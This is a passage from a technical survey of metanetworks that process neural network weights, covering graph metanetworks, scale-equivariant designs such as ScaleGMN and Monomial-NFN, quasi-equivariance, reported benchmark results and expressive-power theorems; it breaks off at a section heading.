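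For convolutional networks, both designs use one node for each feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces. A node for every value would be wasteful, because a 2 × 2 filter has only four weights, but each contributes to about a thousand values on a 32 × 32 image. Lim and colleagues call the compact version, with one node per feature map, a parameter graph.

| Component | Lim and colleagues | Kofinas and colleagues |
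|---|---|---|
| Bias | edge from an extra bias node for the layer | feature of the neuron's node |
| Convolutional filter | a separate edge for each position in the filter, labelled with that position | one edge that holds all the filter's values |
| Residual connection | edge with the fixed value 1 | edge with the fixed value 1 |
| Normalisation layer | two extra nodes with edges to every neuron in the layer | an extra node for each neuron, reached by a single edge |

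Filters come in different sizes, so Kofinas and colleagues pad the smaller ones with zeros. If the largest filter is 5 × 5, a 3 × 3 filter becomes a list of 25 numbers, 16 of them zero. A normalisation layer multiplies each neuron's value by a learned factor and adds a learned constant, so they treat it as a linear layer in which each neuron connects only to its own copy. The factor goes on the edge between them, and the constant goes on the copy's node.

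The bias node lets all the biases in a layer influence one another in one round, as they do in an NFN layer. If the biases were stored on the neurons, this would take at least two rounds unless the metanetwork had a feature for the whole graph.

Both designs also cover the attention layers of transformers, but they treat the attention matrices much like ordinary linear layers and so model the symmetry imperfectly. *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (2024) later corrected this.

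### Markers against false symmetries

A graph neural network treats all nodes alike, so it has more symmetry than the input network. The plain graph doesn't mark which input node is which, so a metanetwork could not distinguish an image from its reflection. NFN-NP would have the same problem without its position codes.

Passing messages in both directions can create another false symmetry. Suppose the edges of the four-weight network had no direction. The same graph would then also describe the reversed network, from y to x, with incoming weights 2 and 3 and outgoing weights 1 and −1. That network computes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(3x), which is −1 at x = 1, whereas the original gives 2.

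Both papers solve this with markers, extra features that identify the role of a node or edge. Each input and output node has its own marker, while all the neurons in a hidden layer share one. Lim and colleagues also mark the direction of each edge. Reordering neurons within a hidden layer leaves the pattern of markers unchanged, so the metanetwork remains equivariant to it. Other reorderings move weights to nodes with different markers, which can change the output.

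Kofinas and colleagues found that removing the node markers lowered accuracy on the MNIST INRs from 91.4% to 83.9% for NG-GNN and from 92.4% to 77.9% for NG-T. The layer markers also let the shared functions act differently at different depths, which partly makes up for the lack of separate parameters for each layer.

### Tracing a forward pass by hand

A forward pass computes a network's output from an input. Navon and colleagues suggested that a metanetwork's ability to reproduce the input network's forward pass indicates its expressive power. Message passing can reproduce the forward pass with one round for each layer of that network.

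Suppose the four-weight network receives the input x = −2. The input node starts at −2 and the other nodes start at 0. In this example, each forward message is the edge's weight times the sender's value, and backward messages are ignored. Each hidden node adds its bias (here 0) to the sum of its messages and applies ReLU. The output node does the same without ReLU, and the input node keeps its value.

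| | x | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| After round 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

In round 1, A receives 1·(−2) = −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and B receives (−1)·(−2) = 2. The output node receives 0, because A and B were both 0 when the round began. In round 2, the output node receives 2·0 + 3·2 = 6, which is f(−2). Storing B before A would swap the two middle columns, but the output would still be 6. The markers are necessary here because the three kinds of node follow different rules.

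In a real metanetwork, the ψ functions can approximate these multiplications, sums and activations as closely as desired. Lim and colleagues prove that a graph metanetwork can express the forward pass of any feedforward network, including an MLP, whose graph has a node for every computed value. They expect a similar result for the compact graphs of convolutional networks but do not prove it. Kofinas and colleagues make the multiplications easier to learn by multiplying each message by a factor computed from the edge.

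Graph metanetworks can also reproduce earlier designs. For the NFN-NP layer, the nodes can collect the layer's sums, a feature for the whole graph can collect the totals, and an edge update can combine them. Lim and colleagues prove this for MLPs and prove a similar result for StatNN. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) extends the comparison, showing that DWSNets, NFNs with position codes and both graph designs are equivalent.

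These theorems concern what a metanetwork could compute with some choice of parameters, but training may not find those parameters. A metanetwork that predicts accuracy from weights alone also has no test images to run through the network. Kofinas and colleagues partly address this with probe features. The metanetwork learns a set of inputs, runs the network being read on them, and adds each neuron's resulting value to its node. This gives the metanetwork direct evidence about the function that network computes, but the metanetwork no longer works from the weights alone.

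### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

The original experiments used small input networks, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Their main contribution was to show that one metanetwork could learn from networks with different architectures.

Lim and colleagues trained two model zoos of about 30,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers each. The first contained CNNs that differed in width, depth and type of normalisation. The second had about 6,000 networks of each of five types: ordinary CNNs, CNNs that read the image as a sequence of pixels, networks that treat it as a set of pixels (DeepSets), residual networks and vision transformers. These networks had between 970 and 87,658 parameters and accuracies from 7.5% to 87.8%.

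The task was to predict test accuracy. DWSNets and NFNs could not process such a mixture, so the team instead used as baselines the flat-list CNN of Eilertsen and colleagues and a model that treated the weights as an unordered set. The table gives Kendall's τ.

| Zoo | Training networks | Set of weights | CNN on flat list | GMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs only | 15,000 | 0.697 | 0.876 | 0.915 |
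| CNNs only | 1,500 | 0.648 | 0.762 | 0.797 |
| CNNs only | narrowest only | 0.683 | 0.760 | 0.870 |
| Five types | 15,000 | 0.559 | 0.883 | 0.908 |
| Five types | 1,500 | 0.290 | 0.758 | 0.828 |
| Five types | narrowest only | 0.380 | 0.566 | 0.780 |

After training on 15,000 networks of mixed types, the GMN put about 95% of pairs in the right order, compared with 94% for the flat-list CNN. When both trained only on the narrowest networks of each type and then ranked wider ones, the GMN scored 89% and the CNN 78%. However, the test networks were at most twice as wide as the training networks, and the comparison did not include StatNN, a strong baseline on the Small CNN Zoo.

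Kofinas and colleagues did include StatNN. Their zoo, the CNN Wild Park, holds 117,241 checkpoints (weights saved during training) from 2,800 CNNs. The CNNs have two to five layers, three filter sizes, six possible activations and residual connections in varying places. No training run contributed checkpoints to both the training and the test data. On this zoo, τ was 0.719 for StatNN, 0.804 for NG-GNN and 0.817 for NG-T.

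Much of this gain came from information about the architecture. Each node in a neural graph has a code for its activation function, and StatNN does not receive these codes. When the team removed them, NG-T fell to 0.728, barely above StatNN, and NG-GNN fell to 0.778. On the Small CNN Zoo, where all networks share one architecture, the graph designs had little advantage. For greyscale CIFAR-10, τ was 0.931 for NG-GNN, 0.935 for NG-T and 0.938 for a graph transformer version of the GMN, compared with 0.934 for NFN-HNP.

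Later results on larger networks are mixed. When Kalogeropoulos and colleagues predicted the accuracy of ResNet-18 image classifiers with about 11 million parameters, a standard GMN reached a τ of 0.900, compared with 0.837 for StatNN. On vision transformers with about 21 million parameters, a GMN with more than one round of messages did not fit in the memory of a 64 GB processor. With a single round, it reached 0.804, below StatNN's 0.877.

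For INR classification, Kofinas and colleagues used the same INRs as Navon and colleagues, with one INR per image:

| Method | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DWSNet | 85.7 | 67.1 |
| NG-GNN | 91.4 | 68.0 |
| NG-T | 92.4 | 72.7 |
| NG-GNN with 64 probes | 94.7 | 74.2 |
| NG-T with 64 probes | 97.3 | 74.8 |

On MNIST, a DWSNet could match the training error of NG-T, the graph version, but did worse on the test data, so NG-T's advantage was in generalisation. The rows with probes are harder to interpret as evidence about reading weights, because running an INR on 64 inputs amounts to looking at 64 points of the picture.

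The third application was learned optimisation. The graph included each weight's gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and running averages of past gradients, and the metanetwork computed the next weight update. Kofinas and colleagues trained each optimiser on a small CNN for Fashion-MNIST, then used it for 1,000 steps on a larger CNN for CIFAR-10. The larger CNN reached 64.4% test accuracy with NG-GNN and 60.8% with NG-T, compared with 59.1% for the best earlier learned optimiser, 58.0% for a version with NFN layers, and 54.8% for the standard optimiser Adam. This is good evidence of transfer, because neither the larger CNN nor the new dataset was used to choose the optimisers' settings. However, it covers only one test task.

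*Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* uses neural graphs for a less demanding task. Adam does most of the training, but about every 1,000 steps a graph network predicts future values of the weights, and training continues from those values. On CNNs and transformers, this method reached Adam's final performance in up to 50% fewer steps.

### What does a graph metanetwork learn?

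A graph metanetwork (GMN) is itself a neural network, and its internal features are no easier to interpret than those of the networks it takes as input. Yeom and Lee (2025) made a first attempt to study these features in *On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks*. They trained a GMN that also respects sign changes to classify the images stored in INRs, and compared its internal features with those of MLPs and CNNs that classified the images directly.

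Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same examples. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n test examples, containing the features that one network computes for it, and let Y be the same for the other network. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ record how similar every pair of examples is within each network. With C = I − (1/n)·11ᵀ, which subtracts averages,

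CKA(X, Y) = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K)·H(L, L)), where H(K, L) = tr(KCLC) / (n − 1)².

A CKA of 1 means the two networks arrange the examples identically, apart from rotation and overall scale. A value near 0 means the arrangements are unrelated.

The GMN reached 95.9% accuracy on MNIST, 77.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 35.7% on CIFAR-10. Yeom and Lee stopped training the MLPs and CNNs once they were about as accurate, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison. On all three datasets, the CKA between MLPs and CNNs was 0.94 or 0.95, while the CKA between GMNs and either type of image classifier was 0.38 to 0.49. Pairs of GMNs that started from different random parameters also had clearly lower CKA than pairs of MLPs or CNNs, and did not become more alike during training.

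The predictions also differed. The next table gives the share of test images that only one network of each pair classified correctly.

| Pair | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GMNs | 4.1 | 13.7 | 22.9 |
| Two MLPs | 2.2 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Two CNNs | 2.3 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| MLP and CNN | 3.3 | 9.3 | 14.5 |
| GMN and MLP | 5.0 | 19.2 | 34.9 |
| GMN and CNN | 5.8 | 17.5 | 35.0 |

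If two classifiers were each right about 36% of the time and their successes were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on about 46% of images. The GMNs and image classifiers were not far from that rate on CIFAR-10. Yeom and Lee also found MNIST images that every GMN classified correctly and every MLP and CNN got wrong, even after the image classifiers had trained further and become more accurate than the GMNs. They suggest that features learned from weights might complement those learned from pixels.

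The GMNs differed from the image classifiers in both input and architecture, so the experiment cannot identify the source of the difference. A comparison with a DWSNet on the same INRs would have helped to separate the two. The high similarity between MLPs and CNNs may also be partly due to stopping their training early, at only 37% to 38% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The study covers one GMN design and one invariant task, so it provides no evidence about metanetworks that edit weights or predict accuracy.

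CKA can show that two networks arrange examples differently, but it does not identify which patterns in the weights a GMN responds to, or whether those patterns mean anything to a person. The disagreement between GMNs is the more practical finding for an audit. Two GMNs with nearly the same overall accuracy can give different results for the same input network because they started training from different random numbers, and an auditor cannot tell from accuracy alone which result to trust.

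## Networks that also respect rescaling of neurons

DWSNets, NFNs and ordinary graph metanetworks give consistent answers when the input network's neurons are reordered, but not when they are rescaled. For example, the small layer used earlier to tell networks apart adds three times each hidden neuron's incoming weight to its outgoing weight, then applies ReLU and sums the results. For the weights (1, −1, 2, 3), it gives 5. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 gives (10, −1, 0.2, 3), which computes the same function, but the updated outgoing weights are 30.2 and 0, so the layer gives 30.2.

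In *Equivariant Polynomial Functional Networks*, Vo, Tran and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on accuracy prediction for the ReLU networks in the Small CNN Zoo. They added one reordered and rescaled copy of every network to both the training and test data, drawing the rescaling factors uniformly between 1 and a maximum. The table gives Kendall's τ.

| Predictor | No copies | Factors up to 10 | Up to 100 | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10,000 |
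|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.915 | 0.894 | 0.853 | 0.523 | 0.516 |
| NFN-NP | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| NFN-HNP | 0.926 | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.891 | 0.601 |

With the largest rescaling factors, NFN-HNP put 20% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4% on the original data, even though half of the test networks were unaltered and the training data contained rescaled examples. Ordinary training probably never produces factors this large, but anyone could apply them to a network without hurting its performance before publishing it.

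### Which factors each activation allows

A neuron can be rescaled when multiplying the activation's input by a factor a only multiplies its output by some factor b, so that σ(ax) = bσ(x) for every x. The next layer can then undo the change by dividing by b.

| Activation | Possible a | Resulting b |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | any positive number | a |
| tanh or sine | 1 or −1 | a |
| x^k | any non-zero number | a^k |

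Charles Godfrey and colleagues proved that, for activations that meet mild conditions, reordering and rescaling are the only invertible linear changes that pass through an activation layer in this way. In *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024), Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis used this result to derive the symmetries of sine networks, which matter because most INRs use sine activations.

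For ReLU, tanh and sine, let q_i be the factor for neuron i, with q_i = 1 for every input and output neuron. The bias b_i becomes q_i·b_i, and the weight from neuron j to neuron i becomes (q_i/q_j)·W_ij. The rescaling of each weight therefore depends on the factors of both neurons it connects, which makes equivariance to rescaling harder to build in than equivariance to reordering.

### ScaleGMN: a graph metanetwork with matching scales

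ScaleGMN, by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, is a graph metanetwork whose features scale with the weights of the input network. When neurons i and j are rescaled by q_i and q_j, the features h_i of node i must always scale by q_i, and the features e(j→i) of the edge from j to i by q_i/q_j. The starting features meet this condition because they are linear functions of the biases and weights with no constant added.

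A metanetwork made only of linear functions would be too weak, so ScaleGMN also needs functions whose output stays the same when their input is rescaled. For positive factors, it divides a feature vector by its length. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), which any MLP can then process. For sign flips, it computes MLP(x) + MLP(−x), which gives the same total whether the input is x or −x.

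Multiplying a linear function by a function that ignores scale gives the main building block:

ScaleEq(x) = Γx ⊙ ρ(x̃).

Γ is a learned matrix, x̃ is the vector after normalising or symmetrising, ρ is an MLP, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If x grows tenfold, Γx grows tenfold and ρ(x̃) stays the same, so the output grows tenfold.

Messages need one more step because their ingredients have different scales. The sender's features scale by q_j and the edge's by q_i/q_j, but the message has to scale by q_i, like the node that receives it. ScaleGMN multiplies the two:

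message from j to i = ScaleEq(Γ₁h_j ⊙ Γ₂e(j→i)).

The sender's factor cancels, since q_j·(q_i/q_j) = q_i. The node then adds its messages and applies ScaleEq to the sum together with its own features, both of which scale by q_i. For a prediction about the whole network, the read-out normalises or symmetrises the features of the hidden nodes, applies an MLP to each and adds the results.

The four-weight network shows the cancellation. Suppose the input node holds 1, every Γ leaves its input unchanged and every ρ equals 1:

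| Weights | Node A | Node B | Message A→y | Message B→y | Sum at y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 2, 3), original | 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| (10, −1, 0.2, 3), first neuron rescaled | 10 | −1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| (1, −1, 3, 2), different function | 1 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

A bidirectional version, ScaleGMN-B, also sends messages backwards. When the scaling factors are positive, this requires reciprocals of the edge features, because the edge from i to k scales by q_k/q_i and a message from k back to i needs the inverse factor, q_i/q_k.

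Kalogeropoulos and colleagues prove that ScaleGMN-B, with sufficiently expressive functions, can simulate the forward pass of an L-layer feedforward network in L rounds and its backward pass, which computes gradients, in 2L rounds. This suggests that the restriction still allows many useful predictions, since many properties of a function depend on its values or gradients. Exactly what ScaleGMN can express remains an open question. An ordinary graph metanetwork can express everything ScaleGMN can, so any advantage of ScaleGMN must come from learning better from limited data.

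### Where ScaleGMN improved on earlier designs

The gains were largest for classifying images stored in sine INRs, where the only rescalings are sign flips. The results in the last column use 20 INRs per image.

| Method | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10, 20 INRs per image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWSNet | 85.7 | 67.1 | 34.5 | 41.3 |
| NFN-NP | 78.5 | 68.2 | 33.4 | 46.6 |
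| NG-GNN | 91.4 | 68.0 | 36.0 | 45.7 |
| ScaleGMN | 96.6 | 80.5 | 36.4 | 56.6 |
| ScaleGMN-B | 96.6 | 80.8 | 38.8 | 57.0 |

On Fashion-MNIST, ScaleGMN also beat NG-T, which reached 74.8% by running each INR on 64 learned inputs. On MNIST, ScaleGMN came within one percentage point of NG-T's 97.3%.

Training the older designs on randomly flipped copies did not close the gap. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised NG-GNN from 68.0% to 72.0% and NFN-NP from 68.2% to 70.3%. For ReLU networks, random rescaling made the older designs worse at predicting accuracy, with τ falling from 0.919 to 0.847 for NFN-NP and from 0.927 to 0.891 for NFN-HNP. The rescaling factors can be arbitrarily large, so no set of random examples can cover them all, and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues had to guess a suitable distribution.

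For accuracy prediction itself, the gains were small. The table gives τ on the Small CNN Zoo, split by activation.

| Predictor | CIFAR-10, ReLU | CIFAR-10, tanh | SVHN, ReLU | SVHN, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.846 | 0.844 |
| NFN-HNP | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.864 | 0.859 |
| NG-GNN | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| ScaleGMN | 0.928 | 0.942 | 0.869 | 0.874 |
| ScaleGMN-B | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.865 | 0.866 |

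The SVHN scores conflict with an earlier result from Zhou and colleagues, who reported 0.931 for NFN-HNP on the undivided data, far above every score here. Splitting the data does not seem to explain the difference, because StatNN's scores barely changed. If the 0.931 figure is right, ScaleGMN did not improve on the best permutation-only result for SVHN.

ScaleGMN-B had the lowest error, 0.0189, on an editing task that involved thickening the digits stored in MNIST INRs. NG-GNN had an error of 0.0206 with 64 probes and 0.0238 without them. The forward-only ScaleGMN had an error of 0.0256, about the same as NFN-NP, so accounting for the rescaling symmetry did not make up for the missing backward messages.

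ScaleGMN covers feedforward and convolutional networks, but not residual connections, normalisation layers or the additional symmetries of softmax.

### Monomial layers and what they lose

Neural functionals, the designs that share parameters across neurons, can also respect rescaling. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks*, describe both symmetries with monomial matrices, which have exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column. Multiplying by such a matrix both reorders and rescales a layer's neurons. For example, [[0, 1], [10, 0]] turns the values (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, 10x₁). The non-zero entries must be positive for ReLU networks and 1 or −1 for tanh and sine networks.

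Monomial-NFN uses linear layers that are equivariant to these matrices. The permutation-only layer for a single matrix had four terms: the old entry, the row sum, the column sum and the total. Rescaling rules out the three sums. Two weights in the same row come from different neurons, j and k, so one scales by q_i/q_j and the other by q_i/q_k, and their sum has no consistent scale. Between two hidden layers, only this remains:

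new weight = p·(old weight) and new bias = s·(old bias).

More mixing is possible at the ends of the network, where the inputs and outputs have fixed scales. The weights entering a neuron in the first hidden layer all scale by the same factor as its bias, so the metanetwork's layer can combine them. It can also combine the weights that run from one neuron in the last hidden layer to the different outputs.

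The resulting layer has very few parameters. For a network with L layers, n₀ inputs and n_L outputs, its parameter count grows in proportion to L + n₀ + n_L, whereas NFN-HNP's grows with the square of that sum. But Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the layer is weak, because a weight between two hidden neurons is updated only from its own previous value.

Vo and colleagues restore the missing connections by using products instead of sums. When they multiply the weight matrices of consecutive layers, the scaling factors of the neurons in between cancel. In the four-weight network, the product W₂W₁ is 2·1 + 3·(−1) = −1 before rescaling and 0.2·10 + 3·(−1) = −1 after. More generally, a product that runs from layer t to layer s scales by the factors of layer s divided by those of layer t.

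To update a weight matrix between two hidden layers, W_s, their layer needs terms with the same scale as W_s itself. It can build one as

(W_s ⋯ W₁) Ψ (W_L ⋯ W_s),

where Ψ is a learned matrix that connects the network's inputs to its outputs. The first product scales by the factors of layer s, and the second by the inverse factors of layer s − 1, as W_s does. The term depends on every weight matrix in the network, so information from all layers can reach each weight. Similar terms include the biases. The new layer is a polynomial in the weights of degree at most L + 1, and Monomial-NFN's equivariant layer is its linear part.

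The two papers use the same INRs and CNNs, so their results can go in one table. The first three columns give accuracy and the last two give τ for CNNs trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | ReLU CNNs | Tanh CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFN-NP | 69.8 | 58.2 | 33.7 | 0.920 | 0.925 |
| NFN-HNP | 66.0 | 57.4 | 31.6 | 0.926 | 0.933 |
| Monomial-NFN | 68.4 | 61.2 | 34.2 | 0.922 | 0.939 |
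| Polynomial layers | 77.6 | 62.8 | 37.2 | 0.933 | 0.940 |

Monomial-NFN performed worse than a permutation-only design on MNIST and on the unaltered ReLU CNNs. Its clearest advantage was stability under rescaling. When neurons were rescaled by factors up to 10,000, its τ was still 0.920, and the polynomial layers had a τ of 0.932. In image editing, neither Monomial-NFN nor the polynomial layers improved on NFN-NP.

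The connections between layers explain only part of the polynomial layers' advantage. Without them, the polynomial metanetwork still reached a τ of 0.929 on the ReLU CNNs, so most of the improvement over Monomial-NFN's 0.922 came from other differences. Size may be one of them, since the polynomial metanetwork had 0.99 million parameters on this task and Monomial-NFN had 0.25 million. On the INRs, the polynomial metanetwork was smaller, with 3.4 to 4.9 million parameters against Monomial-NFN's 16 to 22 million, so size cannot explain its gains there.

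These INR scores are not directly comparable with ScaleGMN's, because NFN-NP reached 69.8% on MNIST in one set of experiments and 78.5% in the other. ScaleGMN beat NFN-NP by 18 points on MNIST and 12 on Fashion-MNIST, while the polynomial layers beat it by 8 and 5. This suggests that ScaleGMN's graph design is stronger, though Vo and colleagues criticise it for using much more memory and time.

### Fewer rescalings in convolutional networks

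ScaleGMN helped much more with INRs, which are MLPs, than with CNNs. In *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, Kuipers, Byrman and colleagues (2025) propose that this is because CNNs have fewer rescalings to exploit.

Their proof represents a convolution as an ordinary weight matrix. Sliding a 2 × 2 filter over a 3 × 3 image gives four outputs, so the matrix has four rows and nine columns. Each row contains the same four filter weights in different places, with zeros elsewhere. In an MLP layer of this size, every row and every column could have its own factor, 13 in all. In the convolution, multiplying only one row by 10 would make its filter weights differ from those in the other rows, so the matrix would no longer represent a convolution. All the rows must therefore share one factor, and all the columns another. A full CNN has one free factor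 per channel, rather than one per value in the feature map.

To test whether this matters, Kuipers and colleagues trained ScaleGMN-B to improve image classifiers by editing their weights in one step. They compared it with a copy that lacked only the normalising or symmetrising step and so did not respect the rescaling symmetry. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10.

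| Classifiers | Before editing (%) | ScaleGMN-B (%) | Symmetry broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh MLPs | 34.5 | 35.4 | 35.0 |
| Tanh CNNs | 37.9 | 50.3 | 51.5 |
| ReLU CNNs | 44.7 | 54.3 | 55.4 |

The symmetry helped slightly with MLPs and hurt slightly with CNNs, as the hypothesis predicts. When training also rewarded small weights, ScaleGMN-B had the lower test loss in all three cases, but numerical problems cut short a CNN run without the symmetry.

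The proof is sound, but the explanation is less certain. The explanation compares a convolution with an MLP layer of the same input and output size, which would have far more weights. The networks in the experiment were closer in size. The CNNs had 48 filters and the MLPs had 96 hidden neurons, with about 5,000 weights each, so the MLPs had only about twice as many free factors. The tasks in the original ScaleGMN experiments also differed. StatNN already ordered about 96% of pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers correctly, which left little room for improvement, while INR classification left plenty. Kuipers and colleagues left out ReLU MLPs, which have the most freedom to rescale, because training was unstable. They attribute the instability to the reciprocals in the backward messages.

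### Quasi-equivariance: allowing any equivalent copy

Monomial-NFN illustrates a general objection to strict equivariance: the more symmetries a layer must respect, the fewer terms it can contain. In *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026) argue that strict equivariance demands more than necessary, because only the function of the edited network should be preserved, and many weight settings compute that function.

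Suppose an edit turns (1, −1, 2, 3) into (1, −1, 4, 3). Given the rescaled copy (10, −1, 0.2, 3), a strictly equivariant metanetwork must output (10, −1, 0.4, 3). But (5, −1, 0.8, 3) computes the same function and would be just as good. Quasi-equivariance permits any such answer. A metanetwork F is quasi-equivariant if, for every symmetry g and all weights θ, there is some symmetry g′ such that

F(gθ) = g′F(θ).

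Strict equivariance is the special case g′ = g. Since g′ is a symmetry, F(gθ) and F(θ) always compute the same function. The converse holds if the chosen group contains all the symmetries, apart from a negligible set of exceptional weights. Quasi-equivariance then means exactly that F maps networks that compute the same function to networks that also share a function. For ReLU networks, mathematicians have proved only for some architectures that reordering and rescaling neurons form such a group.

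The relaxation suits metanetworks that output a new network. A prediction about the whole function must still be strictly invariant, and labels for individual weights must still correspond to those weights.

To build a quasi-equivariant layer, Tran, Guérand and colleagues take a strictly equivariant layer β and apply a learned symmetry α(θ) to its output:

F(θ) = α(θ)β(θ).

Replacing θ with gθ gives g′ = α(gθ)·g·α(θ)⁻¹, which is also a symmetry. For ReLU networks, α assigns each neuron a factor of 1 + ε·sin(z). A small network computes z from StatNN's layer statistics, and ε is a learned number. For attention layers, α uses invertible matrices close to the identity instead of single factors.

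Adding this layer to Monomial-NFN and to a related metanetwork for transformers, Transformer-NFN, produced small but consistent gains:

| Task | Original | Enlarged original | With quasi-equivariant layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU CNN accuracy (τ) | 0.922 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| Accuracy of transformers trained on MNIST (τ) | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.911 |
| Accuracy of transformers trained on news topics (τ) | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.914 |
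| MNIST INRs (%) | 68.4 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST INRs (%) | 61.2 | 61.4 | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-10 INRs (%) | 34.2 | 34.3 | 35.3 |

The new layer added about 3% to 5% more parameters. In the first three rows, the enlarged originals had 58% to 69% more parameters, so size does not explain the gains. Predictions for the ReLU CNNs stayed stable under rescaling, with a τ of 0.924 for factors up to 10,000. In image editing, the error fell from 0.020 to 0.019 for raising contrast and from 0.069 to 0.066 for thickening digits.

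Quasi-equivariance itself probably did not produce these gains, though. The first three tasks are predictions, and a strictly invariant read-out gives the same result for α(θ)β(θ) as for β(θ), so α should have had no effect. Yet for the CNNs, training moved ε from 0.01 to 0.97, which suggests that α did influence the predictions and that the read-out was not strictly invariant. The INRs use sine activations, whose only rescalings are sign flips. A continuous α cannot switch between 1 and −1, so it is trivial for such networks, as Tran, Guérand and colleagues note. If the layer applied other factors to the INRs, it went beyond their symmetries. The improvements may therefore come from relaxing the symmetry itself rather than from choosing freely among equivalent copies.

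On the same CNN and INR tests, the polynomial layers improved on Monomial-NFN by more than the quasi-equivariant layers did. So far, adding terms to a strictly equivariant layer has worked better than relaxing its equivariance, although nobody has yet tried quasi-equivariance on graph metanetworks.

### Has more built-in symmetry always helped?

Respecting more symmetries has not always helped, and the number of symmetries is a poor guide to the benefit. For CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, two designs that respect rescaling helped more with tanh networks, whose neurons have two rescalings each, than with ReLU networks, whose neurons have infinitely many. Compared with the best permutation-only design, ScaleGMN-B raised τ by about 0.009 for tanh networks and 0.001 for ReLU networks. Monomial-NFN raised it by 0.006 for tanh networks and lowered it by 0.004 for ReLU networks. The polynomial layers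 raised it by 0.007 for both.

One possible explanation is that the sign of a tanh neuron depends on its random starting weights, while the scale of a ReLU neuron partly reflects how training went. Unterthiner and colleagues found that training settings alone predict much of a network's accuracy. A metanetwork that ignores scale would then lose information that could help it predict accuracy, while one that ignores signs would lose nothing useful. No experiment has yet distinguished this explanation from the alternative that positive scaling factors are numerically difficult to work with.

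In an audit, the clue would be reliable only if the publisher had no reason to disguise it by rescaling neurons.

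## What a permutation-equivariant metanetwork can and cannot tell apart

An invariant metanetwork is designed to give the same output for every reordered copy of a network. But the restrictions on its layers could also make it give the same output for networks that differ by more than a reordering. In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron work out when this happens. Their theorems cover only designs that respect permutation symmetry alone, which excludes ScaleGMN and the monomial and polynomial layers.

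### Function-level and weight-level targets

What a permutation-equivariant metanetwork can and cannot tell apart depends on the target, the output it should give for each input network. Dayan, Eitan and Maron classify targets by whether they depend only on the function the input network computes, and by whether the output is a prediction or a value for every weight.

| | Prediction | Value for every weight |
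|---|---|---|
| Function-level | test accuracy; the digit stored in an INR | editing a stored image; adapting a network to new data |
| Weight-level | the size of the weights; the curvature of the loss | which weights to remove; the next update in training |

The size of the weights is a weight-level target because rescaling changes it. The squares of the four example weights (1, −1, 2, 3) add up to 15, while those of the rescaled copy (10, −1, 0.2, 3) add up to 110.04. The curvature of the loss describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and researchers use it to estimate a model's uncertainty. Reordering the neurons changes neither the size of the weights nor the curvature.

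The theorems concern approximation. Let f_v be the function that the weights v compute, and let Ψ be a function-level target. A family of metanetworks can approximate Ψ if, for every closed and bounded set K of weight settings and every tolerance ε > 0, the family contains a metanetwork Φ such that

|Ψ(f_v) − Φ(v)| < ε for every v in K.

For weight-level targets, Ψ(v) replaces Ψ(f_v). The input networks are MLPs with one fixed architecture, and the target must be continuous. This excludes accuracy on a finite test set, which jumps when the network's prediction for a single image changes, but a smoothed version of accuracy qualifies.

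### Why the main designs are equally expressive

DWSNets, NFN-HNP, NFN-NP with position codes, GMNs and NG-GNNs can all approximate the same targets. DWSNet and NFN-HNP layers are mathematically equivalent, so the proof only has to connect four designs in a circle. NFN-NP can approximate a DWSNet, a GMN can approximate NFN-NP, an NG-GNN can approximate a GMN, and a DWSNet can approximate an NG-GNN. It is enough to approximate one layer at a time, because each layer's error can be made small enough to keep the total error below any tolerance.

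The step from NG-GNN back to DWSNet shows how this works. A DWSNet can reproduce one round of message passing in four steps:

1. A linear layer copies the features of the two neurons that each weight connects to that weight's position.
2. The same small MLP at every weight computes the forward message, the backward message and the new edge features.
3. A linear layer sums the messages for each neuron and stores the result with its bias.
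4. Another small MLP at every bias computes the neuron's new features.

GMNs and NG-GNNs have equal expressive power, but an NG-GNN may need to be larger to compute the same function. A GMN can store a feature for the whole graph and update it in one round. An NG-GNN has no such feature, so reproducing that update requires passing sums forwards and backwards through all the input network's layers, which takes a number of rounds proportional to that network's depth.

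Neural functional transformers (NFTs) are the exception. They can separate some networks that the other designs cannot, as the counterexample below shows.

### Any continuous function-level prediction is possible

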